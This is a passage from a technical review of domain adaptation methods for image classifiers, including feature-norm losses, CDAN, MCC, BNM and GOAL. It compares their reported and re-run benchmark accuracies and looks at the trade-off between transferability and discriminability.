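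Length only partly explains this. The last layer of the network gives class $k$ the score $w_k^\top f+b_k$ and predicts the class with the highest score. If the constants $b_k$ are zero, the boundary between mugs and staplers passes through the origin, and only the direction of $f$ determines which side it is on. A vector 30 degrees from the boundary stays on its side if the boundary turns by 5 degrees, regardless of the vector's length. But a vector of length 2 is only 1 unit from the boundary, while one of length 20 is 10 units away, so a disturbance of 1.5 units can push the short vector across but not the long one. If disturbances are about equally large for all images, short vectors scatter over a wide range of angles, and even a slight turn of the boundary changes many predictions.

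This model was trained without a domain discriminator. The plot suggests why an unadapted network classifies target images badly, but it doesn't measure any damage from alignment.

Xu and colleagues also had two indirect reasons to suspect that short features were a problem. Researchers who compress networks often assume that parameters or features with small norms carry little information and can be removed. Also, ResNet-101, which generalizes better than the shallower ResNet-50, produces feature maps with larger norms in one of its later stages. Neither argument is strong, because a filter that rarely responds to anything is different from an image with a short feature vector, and a deeper network differs from a shallower one in much more than feature length.

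### Two hypotheses and two losses

Two hypotheses could explain the observation. The misaligned-norm hypothesis is that the problem comes from the difference between the domains' average norms. If so, matching the averages at any shared value should help about equally. The smaller-norm hypothesis is that target norms are too small, in which case raising them should help even if the averages never match.

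Hard adaptive feature norm (HAFN) follows from the misaligned-norm hypothesis. Write $h(x)$ for the norm of the feature vector of image $x$. HAFN pulls the average norm in each domain towards a shared value $R$:

$$L_{\text{HAFN}}=\Big(\frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{x\in S}h(x)-R\Big)^2+\Big(\frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{x\in T}h(x)-R\Big)^2.$$

Training minimizes the class loss on the source plus the norm loss, with a weight of 0.05 on the norm loss and $R=25$ for Office-31 and Office-Home. The method uses no discriminator. Xu and colleagues considered a minimax game over the difference in norms, but concluded that it could make the features follow a random walk without matching the classes.

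HAFN aligns the domains very loosely. It constrains only the average feature norm of each domain, so the features of source and target mugs can have norms of exactly 25 and still point in different directions.

It can also be hard to train. If the average norm is 10 and $R$ is 25, each squared difference is 225, which contributes about 11 to the objective after weighting. A classifier that guesses among 31 categories has a class loss of only 3.4. The norm loss can therefore dominate early training, before the network has learned the source classes.

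Stepwise adaptive feature norm (SAFN) removes the fixed goal. For each image, it takes the norm under the previous weights $\theta_0$, adds a small step $\Delta r$, and asks the new weights $\theta$ to reach the sum:

$$L_{\text{SAFN}}=\frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{x\in S}\big(h(x;\theta)-h(x;\theta_0)-\Delta r\big)^2+\frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{x\in T}\big(h(x;\theta)-h(x;\theta_0)-\Delta r\big)^2.$$

When training computes the gradient, $\theta$ still equals $\theta_0$, so every bracket equals $-\Delta r$. The gradient is then $-2\Delta r$ times the gradient of the average norms. SAFN therefore pushes every feature vector outward equally hard, whether its length is 2 or 200. It never compares the two domains, and the push does not stop at any norm. Xu and colleagues say that early stopping can end training before the norm loss starts to hurt classification, but choosing when to stop is difficult without target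 labels.

### Why exact matching seemed unnecessary

Matching the average norms at $R=1$ already improved on the source-only model. This favours the misaligned-norm hypothesis, since a norm of 1 is not large. But accuracy also depended on $R$, whereas it should have been about the same for every $R$ if only the mismatch mattered. When Xu and colleagues varied $R$ from 5 to 35 on VisDA-2017 and on transfer from Amazon to webcam pictures, accuracy rose before it began to fall. They attribute the fall to exploding gradients from the norm penalty.

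SAFN did better than HAFN without matching the average feature norms, scoring 85.7% against 83.9% on Office-31 and 88.1% against 86.3% on ImageCLEF-DA. The step size made little difference between 0.2 and 0.5 on VisDA-2017, or between 0.5 and 2.0 on the Amazon-to-webcam task. Xu and colleagues concluded that exact matching is unnecessary once the target features have large norms.

They also tried a version of SAFN with a final value $R$, meant to stop the norms from growing forever, and the results changed only slightly. But the published formula sets each image's target norm at $\max(h(x;\theta_0)+\Delta r,\,R)$, which makes $R$ a lower bound, so short vectors are pulled up to $R$ and long ones keep growing. Capping the norms would require $\min$ instead of $\max$, so it is hard to say what this check tested.

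The comparison between HAFN and SAFN supports the conclusion only weakly. SAFN acts on individual images instead of averages, and its gradient stays small, so it may just be easier to optimize. It also lengthens both source and target features. A cleaner test would lengthen only the target features in one run and only the source features in another. The smaller-norm hypothesis predicts a gain in the first run and little or none in the second.

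### Accuracy in the original and later tests

SAFN's original results were impressive for a method with no discriminator. On Office-Home it scored 67.3%, compared with 57.6% for DANN, and on VisDA-2017 76.1%, compared with 57.4%. On Office-31 its 85.7% beat DANN's 82.2% but fell short of CDAN's 86.6%. The largest part of that shortfall came from the Amazon-to-webcam task, where SAFN scored 88.8% and CDAN 93.1%. CDAN had an advantage in this comparison, because its figures came from averaging predictions over ten crops of each image, while SAFN used one central crop. (Xu and colleagues also report large gains when the target lacks some of the source classes.)

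As with BSP, the DANN baseline was weak. Two later comparisons, Transfer-Learn and *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2021), each ran both methods in a common implementation. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim tried 100 random settings for each method on each task, chose the best using target labels, and averaged five runs.

| Dataset | Method | Original | Transfer-Learn | Musgrave and colleagues |
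|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | Source-only | 76.1 | 79.5 | 81.3 |
| | DANN | 82.2 | 86.1 | 86.7 |
| | AFN | 85.7 | 88.6 | 85.0 |
| Office-Home | Source-only | 46.1 | 58.4 | 62.6 |
| | DANN | 57.6 | 65.2 | 65.7 |
| | AFN | 67.3 | 68.2 | 63.7 |
| VisDA-2017 | Source-only | 52.4 | 51.7 | – |
| | DANN | 57.4 | 79.5 | – |
| | AFN | 76.1 | 75.0 | – |

AFN's accuracy held up well in the Transfer-Learn runs, but its lead over DANN shrank from 9.7 points to 3.0 on Office-Home and became a deficit of 4.5 points on VisDA-2017. The VisDA-2017 figures in the table are averages over classes. Over all images, AFN trailed DANN by only 0.5 points, with 74.4% against 74.9%.

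DALIB's figures for DANN, 65.5% on Office-Home and 72.9% on VisDA-2017, are also higher than the original ones. In *A Study of Unsupervised Evaluation Metrics for Practical and Automatic Domain Adaptation* (2023), DANN reached 62.9% on Office-Home with default settings and 64.5% after tuning. Even Transfer-Learn's source-only model beat DANN's result on Office-Home in the original comparison.

AFN's gain over a source-only model is more reliable on VisDA-2017, where it was 23.7 points originally and 23.3 in the Transfer-Learn runs. On Office-Home, the gain was 21.2 points originally, 9.8 in the Transfer-Learn runs, and only 1.1 in the tests by Musgrave and colleagues. Their figures aren't directly comparable with the others, because they trained on 80% of the images and tested on target images held out from training. They also started every run from a network already fine-tuned on the source,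 which leaves less room for any method to improve accuracy. But DANN was tested under the same conditions and still beat AFN by about two points on both datasets.

In the same study, AFN achieved little of DANN's improvement on transfer from plain handwritten digits to digits over colour photographs. The source-only model scored 57.7%, AFN 60.9% and DANN 93.8%. If short target features were the main obstacle to transfer in general, lengthening them should have helped much more here.

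Using target labels to select settings may have favoured DANN. Musgrave and colleagues also selected settings by a label-free score that rewards confident and varied target predictions. AFN then lost 3.4 points on average relative to the best settings, and DANN lost 9.3. With a different label-free score, AFN lost 9.6 points and DANN lost 5.5. The losses varied so much between tasks that neither result is much evidence of which method is safer in practice.

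### Norms and singular values

The squared feature norms in a batch and the squared singular values of its feature matrix have the same sum, $\sum_i\|f_i\|^2=\sum_j\sigma_j^2$. BSP lowers this sum by shrinking the largest singular value, and SAFN raises it by increasing the feature norms, yet both papers reported gains.

The contradiction disappears once total length is separated from how the length is divided among directions. Take the singular values 10, 2 and 1 again:

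| Change to the features | Singular values | Sum of squares | Share of the weakest direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 2, 1 | 105 | 1.0% |
| Double every vector | 20, 4, 2 | 420 | 1.0% |
| Halve the strongest direction | 5, 2, 1 | 30 | 3.3% |
| Halve the strongest, then double every vector | 10, 4, 2 | 120 | 3.3% |

Uniform scaling therefore can't correct the imbalance that Chen and colleagues blamed for the loss of class detail. The last row has both a larger total and a more even spectrum than the original, so both explanations could apply to the same network.

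Luo and colleagues oversimplify when they summarize the two papers as finding that larger norms are more transferable and smaller norms more discriminative. Chen and colleagues measured discriminability with a scatter ratio, which doesn't change when all the features shrink by the same factor, and their argument was about the dominance of a few directions.

SAFN also scales features unevenly. It tries to add the same amount to every vector's length, so short vectors grow more in proportion. In a batch of two vectors at right angles, with lengths 10 and 1, the weaker direction holds 1% of the total squared length. Adding 5 to each length raises that share to 14%. If both vectors instead combine the two directions, as $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$ do, lengthening them by the same amount leaves the shares unchanged. So SAFN could flatten the spectrum in batches where the weak directions belong mostly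 to the short vectors. Plotting the singular values before and after SAFN would show whether this happens in practice.

A better experiment would control length and shape separately. One could train four DANNs on the same task, using a loss like HAFN's to hold the average feature norm at 10 in two of them and at 30 in the other two. At each norm, one network would also have a penalty on the strongest direction's share, $\sigma_1^2/\sum_j\sigma_j^2$, which uniform scaling can't reduce. Probes trained with target labels would measure the class information in each network's features. If Chen and colleagues are right, the shape penalty should improve the probes' accuracy at both norms. If Xu and colleagues are right, the networks' own target accuracy should be higher at norm 30, with or without the penalty. It would also be useful to repeat the four runs without a discriminator, because the short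 features appeared before alignment.

Tests by Musgrave and colleagues already give some evidence that adding AFN or BSP makes little difference once DANN is well tuned. Adding AFN raised accuracy on Office-31 from 86.7% to 86.8% and left Office-Home at 65.7%. Adding BSP instead lowered them to 86.1% and 65.3%. BSP did raise accuracy on the digits over photographs from 93.8% to 95.9%, while AFN made no real difference there.

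### Other explanations for the gain

Ordinary training on source labels would be expected to produce a difference in norms. When the classifier already gets a source image right, lengthening the feature vector without changing its direction raises the correct class's score further above the others and lowers the class loss. Training therefore encourages long source features, but no term in the loss encourages long target features. On this view, short target features are a side effect of source training and may be a symptom of poor recognition rather than a cause of it. It would be useful to measure the feature norms of source images held out from training. If these were also small, part of the difference would come from fitting the training images rather than from the change of domain.

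AFN's benefit must come mostly from other changes in the network as it learns to produce longer vectors, rather than from the length alone. If we multiply every target vector in the source-only model by the same factor, so that the average target norm equals the source's, no predictions change when the last layer has no constants $b_k$. With constants, a few might change, because the model predicts the class with the largest constant for vectors very close to the origin.

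Xu and colleagues ran AFN on VisDA-2017 with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the unlabelled target images, and accuracy rose with each increase. This suggests that the target images contribute to AFN's effect and that the norm loss does more than regularize training on the source.

#### Norm as confidence

The most likely explanation is that larger feature norms make the network's predictions more confident. With two classes, if a target image scores 2 for "mug" and 1 for "stapler", the network gives "mug" a probability of 73%. Doubling the feature vector doubles both scores and raises that probability to 88%. Increasing a target vector's norm thus raises the probability of the class that already scores highest, whether or not it is correct, and the shared weights extend this effect to similar images. Entropy minimization, an older technique, rewards confident target predictions directly.

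If AFN works mainly in this way, entropy minimization should do about as well and fail on the same tasks. In the tests by Musgrave and colleagues, it scored 85.8% on Office-31 and 66.7% on Office-Home, ahead of AFN on both. On the digits over photographs it scored 56.4%, so both methods stayed close to the source-only model where DANN did best. However, Xu and colleagues gained 1.4 points on Office-31 and 0.8 on ImageCLEF-DA by adding entropy minimization to SAFN, which suggests that the two methods' effects don't fully overlap. This evidence isn't conclusive, because two techniques with identical effects might still add up if each is too weak alone.

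Greater confidence also does not prove greater accuracy, because a norm loss can raise a network's confidence on target images without changing its accuracy. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that one can compute a network's confidence on target data but not its accuracy. It estimates target accuracy at each confidence level by scaling down the source accuracy at that level by the estimated overall drop between domains. If a group of source predictions is 95% correct and overall accuracy is estimated to fall by a fifth, the estimate for the matching target group is 76%.

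Feature length also affects confidence measures designed to be geometric. Cheng and colleagues give more weight to target images with a large gap between the two highest class scores, after normalizing the gap with the classifier's weights. This removes the scale of the classifier but not that of the features, so doubling a feature vector's length still doubles the gap (again ignoring the constants). Their main method freezes the extractor, so training can't increase the gap by lengthening the features, but it could if the method were combined with AFN.

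#### Norm as temperature

Multiplying every feature vector by $c$ has the same effect on the class probabilities as dividing the softmax temperature by $c$. The softmax divides the class scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so a low temperature makes the probabilities more extreme. Scaling the features doesn't change which class has the highest probability, but it does change training, because images the network already classifies with near certainty contribute almost no gradient.

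The effect of varying $R$ might be partly an effect of softmax temperature. Suppose the 31 classes of Office-31 have weight vectors of length 1 that are spread as far apart as possible, and that a feature vector points exactly along the correct one. With a norm of 1, the probability of the correct class is only 9%. With a norm of 5 it is 85%, and at 25 it is almost 100%. A small $R$ would then keep the class loss high even for perfectly placed features. Real classifiers can lengthen their weight vectors to compensate, although weight decay discourages this. The confound is easy to remove from the four-network experiment by dividing the scores by three in the networks with norm 30, which makes them the same size as at norm 10.

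AFN also changes dropout, which sets random entries of the feature vector to zero during training. Standard dropout enlarges the remaining entries to preserve the average, but when half of the entries are dropped, this doubles the expected squared norm. Xu and colleagues enlarge them by less, so that the expected squared norm is the same in training and testing. The average scores are then about 41% larger in testing than in training, which makes test predictions more confident without changing the predicted class. This change to dropout is another difference between AFN and competing methods.

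The tests of network width are also evidence against a special role for any particular norm. Accuracy hardly changed as the feature vector grew from 500 to 2,000 entries, which doubles the norm if the typical entry stays the same size.

### Methods that fix every norm

Putting all feature vectors on a sphere gives them the same norm, so source and target norms can't differ. Luo and colleagues describe one such method, robust spherical domain adaptation (RSDA), which trains adversarially in a spherical feature space and improves the precision and robustness of pseudo-labels. Since adaptation can work in this space, it doesn't require growing norms. This evidence is easier to reconcile with the misaligned-norm hypothesis, or with the view that only angles matter, than with the smaller-norm hypothesis. But RSDA also changes how the network uses pseudo-labels, so we can't attribute its accuracy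 to the fixed norm. A more informative experiment would fix the norm in an otherwise unchanged DANN, at several radii and with the temperature adjusted to match.

Work from 2026 continues to use these ideas without separating them. *Trust-Aware Joint Feature-Prediction Discrepancy for Robust Domain Adaptation* (2026) cites a method that combines conditional adversarial alignment with feature norm alignment. *COSMO* (2026), which studies adaptation without source data, examined an unadapted model on 4,365 target images in 65 classes and found 43.6% accuracy and substantial overlap between classes. It normalizes each class's average feature vector before describing how the classes are arranged, so the description does not depend on the lengths of those vectors. It also warns that well-separated clusters may still fit the classifier's decision regions imperfectly. Increasing the feature norms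 of a cluster that points into the wrong region only moves it further into that region.

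## Experiments that change the training objective

The gains from AFN and BSP are hard to interpret because target accuracy can rise when the classes separate better, when the domains lie closer together, or when the classifier fits the target better. Changing the training objective can test the trade-off between transferability and discriminability more directly, but only if studies measure both properties, and many of them rely mostly on accuracy. If a new objective produces features with a lower A-distance and a lower ideal joint error than DANN's, then DANN's loss of discriminability is not an unavoidable result of adaptation.

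### Alignment that uses the predicted class

CDAN trains the extractor against the discriminator, as DANN does, but changes the discriminator's input. It multiplies every entry of the feature vector $f$ by every class probability in the prediction $p$, which gives the table $f p^\top$. Suppose an image has features $(2,1)$ and the classifier gives "mug" a probability of 0.9 and "stapler" 0.1. The discriminator then receives $(1.8,0.9)$ in the mug column and $(0.2,0.1)$ in the stapler column. It can therefore compare webcam mugs with Amazon mugs, whereas DANN's discriminator has to find class-specific differences from $f$ alone.

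CDAN and DANN have the same condition for perfect alignment. The columns of the table add up to $f$, so if the tables have the same distribution in both domains, the features do too. Conversely, the same classifier computes $p$ from $f in both domains, so matching features produce matching tables. In the sliding example of Zhao and colleagues, source and target points with the same feature value, such as 0.75, get the same prediction. CDAN's discriminator can therefore do no better than guess, even though the classifier gets every target point wrong. Any advantage CDAN has over DANN must therefore come from the path that training takes or from incomplete alignment.

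CDAN's alignment depends on the classifier's predictions, so wrong predictions can align the wrong classes. If the classifier puts most of the probability on "mug" for 100 webcam images and 20 of them are staplers, the reversed gradient pushes those 20 towards Amazon mugs as well. One version of CDAN gives uncertain images less weight, using $1+e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the prediction. With 31 classes, this weight ranges only from about 1.03 to 2, so a pure guess still gets about half the weight of a certain prediction, and a confident mistake gets full weight.

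CDAN usually beats DANN, but the margin varies with the implementation. *Less Confusion More Transferable* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) lists 73.9% for CDAN and 57.4% for DANN on VisDA-2017. Transfer-Learn's re-run of plain DANN scored 79.5%, higher than both. These accuracies don't show whether CDAN's features separate the classes better than DANN's.

*Towards Category and Domain Alignment* measured both transferability and discriminability. Its method keeps the alignment unchanged and adds a second extractor, which learns from source images to produce features that do not reveal the class. The classifier receives both sets of features joined together. The joint error, which measures discriminability, was much lower than DANN's on VisDA-2017. The A-distance, which measures transferability, stayed close to DANN's on two Office-31 tasks. These results suggest that the method improves discriminability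 without reducing transferability, but the two measurements come from different datasets.

The method's own account also doesn't easily explain the lower joint error. The added features are supposed to contain no class information, and at test time they come from randomly drawn source images, so they carry no information about the particular target image being classified. If the probe used features that the second extractor computed from the target images themselves, it received information that the deployed classifier lacks, but the paper doesn't specify which features the probe used. With DANN, the method reaches 61.2% accuracy on Office-Home, which is above the original DANN result of 57.6% but below the re-run's 65.2%.

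### Changing the balance during training

Another approach keeps both goals and adjusts their weights. Xiao and Zhang, who had tracked class separation and domain distance as DANN trained, proposed dynamic weighted learning. As Luo and colleagues describe it, the method balances alignment against class separation using a statistical distance between the domains' features and the scatter ratio from discriminant analysis. Alignment can then get more weight while the domains are far apart and less once the classes start to merge.

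Dynamic weighted learning computes proxies for transferability and discriminability as it trains. Without target labels, a scatter ratio for the target has to rely on the network's own predictions, so it would look excellent even if the network had mistaken all the mugs for staplers and all the staplers for mugs. On ImageCLEF-DA, the method reached 90.5% accuracy, against 85.0% for DANN. That supports the weighting as a practical method, but accuracy can't show that the true classes stayed separate.

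One can also reconcile the gradients themselves. Let $g_y$ be the gradient of the class loss and $g_d$ the gradient of the alignment term. If their inner product is negative, a step that improves alignment makes source classification worse. Removing the conflicting part gives

$$g_d' = g_d-\frac{g_d^\top g_y}{\|g_y\|^2}\,g_y .$$

With $g_y=(1,0)$ and $g_d=(-1,1)$, the corrected alignment gradient is $(0,1)$, which no longer opposes the class loss.

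This protects the source classes, but DANN is most likely to do damage in the target domain. Suppose a feature separates webcam mugs from webcam staplers but has no effect on how the model classifies Amazon pictures. The class loss then has no gradient along that feature, so the two gradients don't conflict and alignment can remove the feature. Gradient conflict therefore measures only the part of the trade-off that is detectable from source labels.

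### Terms that separate the target predictions

Entropy minimization makes target predictions more confident, but it does not prevent the network from putting every image in one class. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Discriminability and Diversity in Domain Adaptation*, propose batch nuclear-norm maximization (BNM) to prevent that collapse. Put the predictions for $B$ target images and $C$ classes into a table $A$, one image per row. BNM adds a term to the objective that raises

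$$\|A\|_*=\sum_{i=1}^{\min(B,C)}\sigma_i ,$$

the sum of the table's singular values. Confident predictions increase the sum of their squares. Predictions spread over several classes increase the number of singular values that are well above zero, which is roughly the rank of the table. The nuclear norm rises with both.

Jin and colleagues designed minimum class confusion (MCC) for the same purpose. For each pair of classes it adds up the products of their probabilities over the batch:

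$$C_{jk}=\sum_i w_i\,p_{ij}\,p_{ik}.$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability that image $i$ belongs to class $j$, and $w_i$ gives slightly more weight to confident predictions. The method then divides each row of $C$ by its sum, and the loss is the sum of the off-diagonal entries. An image raises the loss if the model splits its probability between "car" and "truck", but not if the model is certain it is a car. Jin and colleagues chose to penalize this confusion because a source-only model had labelled over a quarter of the real cars in VisDA-2017 as trucks.

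A batch of four images and two classes shows how the three losses differ. Training lowers entropy and MCC and raises the nuclear norm.

| Predictions for the four images | Average entropy (bits) | Nuclear norm | MCC loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50% mug, 50% stapler | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| All 99% mug | 0.08 | 1.98 | 1.00 |
| Three certain mugs, one certain stapler | 0 | 2.73 | 0 |
| Two certain mugs, two certain staplers | 0 | 2.83 | 0 |

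Entropy is almost at its best value when every image is predicted to be a mug. MCC's loss is as bad in that case as for pure guessing, because dividing by the row sums magnifies the few traces of "stapler" that remain. The nuclear norm, which BNM maximises, also rises when a second class appears, but it keeps rising as the split becomes even. When the predictions are fully confident, it equals the sum of the square roots of the predicted class counts. If nine of ten images are mugs, the correct predictions give $3+1=4$, while wrongly predicting five of each gives 4.47. BNM protects rare classes partly by favouring equal shares, which is the wrong correction under label shift.

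Small batches cause the same problem even in balanced data. Cui and colleagues calculated that with 126 equally common classes, a random batch of 126 images misses 36.4% of them, and a batch of 63 misses 60.4%. BNM then pushes predictions towards classes that aren't in the batch. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the method works less well with many classes, and they address this by computing the norm over several batches. In Luo and colleagues' tests on DomainNet, which has about 600,000 images in 345 classes, BNM scored 25.3%, below the source-only model's 26.6%.

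Cui and colleagues use "discriminability" to mean the confidence of the predictions. A probe measures how well the features separate the classes, so a higher nuclear norm isn't evidence that alignment has stopped removing class information. Swapping the names "mug" and "stapler" in every prediction would also leave all three losses in the table unchanged. The losses make the network more confident in whatever grouping the source classifier starts with.

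### Closer domains without an alignment term

Minimum class confusion (MCC) is most relevant to the trade-off when it is the only adaptation loss. Jin and colleagues trained a network with only the source classification loss and MCC on the target data, then measured discriminability by the ideal joint error and transferability by the A-distance. The ideal joint error was lower than for mainstream adaptation methods. On transfer from Amazon to webcam images, the A-distance was also lower, and close to that of a network trained with true labels from both domains.

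The labelled network had no discriminator and was not otherwise trained to hide the domain, yet its features were hard to tell apart by domain. Learning the same classes in both domains was enough to bring the features together. On this task, then, good class separation is compatible with a small A-distance, and the damage that Chen and colleagues found in DANN must come from aligning without target labels. The evidence is limited to charts, and the A-distance for this setting was reported for only one task, from a nearly balanced dataset. Under strong label shift, however, features that reveal the class must also reveal something about the domain.

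MCC's accuracy has held up better than that of most methods from the period. Jin and colleagues reported 89.4% on Office-31 and 78.8% on VisDA-2017. In the later comparison by Luo and colleagues, MCC led DANN by 3.5 points on Office-31, 7.2 on Office-Home and 4.1 on VisDA-2017. The DANN accuracies in that comparison are the same as those from Transfer-Learn's re-runs.

Kundu, Kulkarni and colleagues (2022) could not use an alignment term in *Balancing Discriminability and Transferability for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* because they were working on source-free adaptation. In this setting, a vendor trains a network on private source data and passes only the network to a client, who adapts it to unlabelled target images. Nobody holds both sets of images, so no discriminator can compare the two domains.

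Their method makes each domain more generic separately. For street scenes, they tried replacing photographs with drawings of their edges. Edges differed less between synthetic and real streets, but they left out the colour and texture that distinguish a road from a pavement, and accuracy fell. Kundu and colleagues therefore mix a little of the generic version into the original:

$$z_m=\lambda z_g+(1-\lambda)z .$$

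For object classification, $z$ is an image's feature vector and $z_g$ is the average feature vector of several heavily restyled copies of the same image. The experiments use $\lambda=0.1$.

Kundu and colleagues measured transferability and discriminability on frozen features for one Office-Home task, from clip art to ordinary photographs. Their curves show a trade-off as $\lambda$ grows, with a range at low values where transferability improves and most class information survives. The evidence on transferability is weak because they trained the domain classifier on the original data and tested it on the mixed data, so its errors could rise merely because mixing had changed the features. A new classifier trained on mixed features might separate the domains easily. They also took both measurements on the vendor's network, before the client had adapted it.

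On Office-Home, adding the restyled images raised the accuracy of NRC, an existing source-free method, from 72.2% to 72.8%, and feature mixing raised it further to 73.8%. The reported gain for DANN, from 57.6% to 67.2%, uses the old baseline. Measured from the re-run baseline of 65.2%, the gain would be two points.

### Both properties in one trained network

Luo and colleagues' experiments come closest to the test needed to examine the trade-off. Their method, GOAL, combines the source class loss and entropy minimization with the two nuclear-norm terms from their theory, one for class separation and one for class-by-class alignment.

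GOAL trains in two stages. The first is a warm-up that aligns the domains as wholes and separates only the source classes. The second freezes the main network and trains two small layers and the classifier, using pseudo-labels for the target domain. Because this stage trains so little of the network, batches can hold up to 16,000 images, enough to estimate the subspaces of many classes.

Luo and colleagues compared features on ImageCLEF-DA with and without the two geometric terms, using scatters of the target features and cosines between source and target directions.

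| Measure | Without the terms | With the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Between-class scatter | 0.086 | 0.537 |
| Within-class scatter | 0.912 | 0.450 |
| Scatter ratio | 0.095 | 1.194 |
| Cosine between domains | 0.670 | 0.994 |
| Cosine between domains, class by class | 0.707 | 0.909 |

Both properties improved a lot together, which is good evidence against a strict trade-off. The evidence for transferability is less independent, though, because the cosines measure almost exactly what the loss optimizes. Two sets of features can span the same subspace and still occupy different parts of it, so an A-distance from a new discriminator would have been a more independent check. The comparison also lacks a DANN, so it doesn't show how much of DANN's damage the method avoids.

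The theory allows a transfer weight $\lambda$ of up to 2.41 times the weight on class separation. Luo and colleagues varied $\lambda$ on four datasets and found higher accuracy inside that range than at zero or above the limit. They checked the range using only accuracy, so the results do not show that transferability and discriminability were both high throughout it. Lower accuracy at zero would be expected under almost any theory, because that setting removes the class-by-class alignment term.

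Removing one component at a time gives a better idea of what each contributes:

| Version of GOAL | ImageCLEF-DA | Office-31 | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 91.3 | 93.3 | 68.6 |
| No class-separation term | 87.7 | 90.6 | 64.2 |
| No alignment term | 90.6 | 91.1 | 65.7 |
| No entropy minimization | 91.2 | 92.6 | 68.1 |
| No warm-up | 90.9 | 93.1 | 68.2 |

Class separation contributed more than alignment on all three datasets, but each term helped when the other was already present. If more alignment always reduced discriminability, and discriminability limited accuracy, adding the alignment term should have lowered accuracy. The smallest differences are unreliable, because the main results list the complete method at 93.8% on Office-31, half a point above the figure here, and that gap is larger than the apparent effect of warm-up on any of these datasets.

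GOAL's gain in the Office-31 average came mostly from two of the six tasks. It beat RSDA, the spherical method with the highest average among earlier methods, by 6.4 points from webcam to Amazon pictures and by 9.1 from SLR to Amazon. On the other four tasks, the two methods were within a point of each other. On Office-Home, GOAL reached 68.6%, behind MCC at 72.4% and RSDA at 73.1%.

#### When the pseudo-labels are wrong

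Luo and colleagues attribute the weak Office-Home result to unreliable pseudo-labels. After warm-up, the pseudo-labels were right about 45% of the time on average, 10 to 14 points better than after source-only training. Keeping only predictions with a confidence above 0.5 raised accuracy to about 70% and retained about 55% of the images. A threshold of 0.8 raised accuracy to about 85%.

Even then, about one label in seven is wrong, and the errors may not be random. Luo and colleagues argue that correct examples dominate each class's strongest directions. When they checked this on Office-31 and VisDA-2017, correctly labelled images lay much closer to those directions than mislabelled ones. This supports the method where most labels in a class are right, but the method doesn't protect a class in which most are wrong.

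On DomainNet, the source-only model averaged 26.6%, GOAL without warm-up 27.3%, and GOAL with warm-up 33.3%. Nearly all of the gain required the warm-up, and without it GOAL did worse than the source-only model when the source was clip art or photographs. The warm-up includes aligning whole domains, which may help early on, when predictions are too poor for class-by-class alignment.

### Graphs and neighbours

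*SPA++* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) relies further on the structure of the target data. It treats each batch of images as a graph, with stronger links between images whose features are more similar. It computes the eigenvalues of each graph's Laplacian, a matrix that records how the images are connected, and penalizes the difference between the source and target eigenvalues. It then gives each target image a pseudo-label, which a second loss weights by how strongly the image's nearest neighbours in a stored bank of target features support that label. SPA++ also requires consistent predictions for altered copies of an image.

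The eigenvalue penalty constrains the features much less than adversarial alignment does. With cosine similarity, applying the same rotation to every target feature vector leaves the links unchanged, and therefore the eigenvalues too, so the penalty could be zero even when a discriminator separates the domains perfectly. Renaming the classes doesn't change the penalty either. This weaker constraint may be an advantage because it puts less pressure on the extractor to erase detail, but the classifier and the pseudo-labels then have to match the source classes to the target classes.

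On 12 DomainNet tasks, SPA++ averaged 62.1%, compared with 43.3% for the source-only model, 47.2% for DANN and 49.1% for CDAN. The best competing method was 9.5 points behind. That gap is too large to dismiss as noise, but it is less clear that matching the graphs produced it. A batch of 32 images from 345 equally common classes has, on average, only one or two pairs from the same class, so its graph holds little information about how the classes are arranged. The neighbour loss, by contrast, can use the whole bank. Xiao and colleagues say that their ablations support both parts, and that their analysis favours SPA++ in discriminability as well as transferability, neither of which the accuracies alone could establish.

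The baselines in this comparison are also a reason for caution. On the same 12 pairs of domains, the figures that Luo and colleagues list average 44.1% for the source-only model and 43.1% for DANN. DANN is one point worse than the source-only model in their paper but almost four points better in the paper by Xiao and colleagues, with the same type of network. Xiao and colleagues tested on held-out target images, which may explain part of the difference.

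### Adding an adversarial term to the newer losses

A discriminator may add nothing if class-aware losses already align the domains. Two of the studies tested this by adding a discriminator to such losses. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Method | Added term | Office-31 | Office-Home | VisDA-2017 | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | DANN | 0.0 | – | +0.6 | – |
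| MCC | CDAN | −0.2 | – | +1.6 | – |
| GOAL | CDAN | +0.3 | +1.1 | +1.3 | +1.6 |

On Office-31 the adversarial term makes no clear difference. On the harder datasets it adds about one to one and a half points in most cases, much less than DANN gains over a source-only model. The averages show no large net loss, but they can conceal losses in particular classes. When Jin and colleagues added DANN to MCC on VisDA-2017, accuracy on trucks rose from 36.9% to 49.6%, while accuracy on cars fell from 71.5% to 55.1%. Mean accuracy over these two similar classes fell by just under two points.

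All the results in the table come from ResNet-50 or ResNet-101 networks pretrained on ImageNet. With a vision transformer that has more general features, a discriminator could improve accuracy less and erase more class detail, but the ResNet results can't show which effect would be larger. Luo and colleagues varied the pretraining but kept ResNet-50. GOAL scored about 1.7 points lower with MoCo v2, which learns from ImageNet pictures without their labels, than with supervised pretraining. Its success therefore doesn't depend heavily on labelled pretraining, but they didn't test a stronger network or compare results with and without a discriminator.

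## Benchmark comparisons across kinds of shift

Whether alignment beats the source-only model depends largely on how the two domains differ. DANN usually helps when both contain the same classes in similar proportions. It often does worse than no adaptation when the target lacks some classes or has them in very different proportions. It also often does worse on several natural shifts, such as the change from one hospital's tissue slides to another's.

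### The same classes in both domains

The synthetic and real images in VisDA-2017 share the same twelve classes. In the results table in Xu and colleagues' *Larger Norm More Transferable*, DANN raised mean accuracy by five points but lowered it on five of the classes. The table also includes MCD and the deep adaptation network (DAN), which has no discriminator and instead uses a statistical distance to bring the feature distributions together.

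| Class | Source-only | DANN | DAN | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | 55.1 | 81.9 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Bicycle | 53.3 | 77.7 | 63.0 | 60.9 |
| Bus | 61.9 | 82.8 | 76.5 | 83.7 |
| Car | 59.1 | 44.3 | 42.0 | 64.0 |
| Horse | 80.6 | 81.2 | 90.3 | 88.9 |
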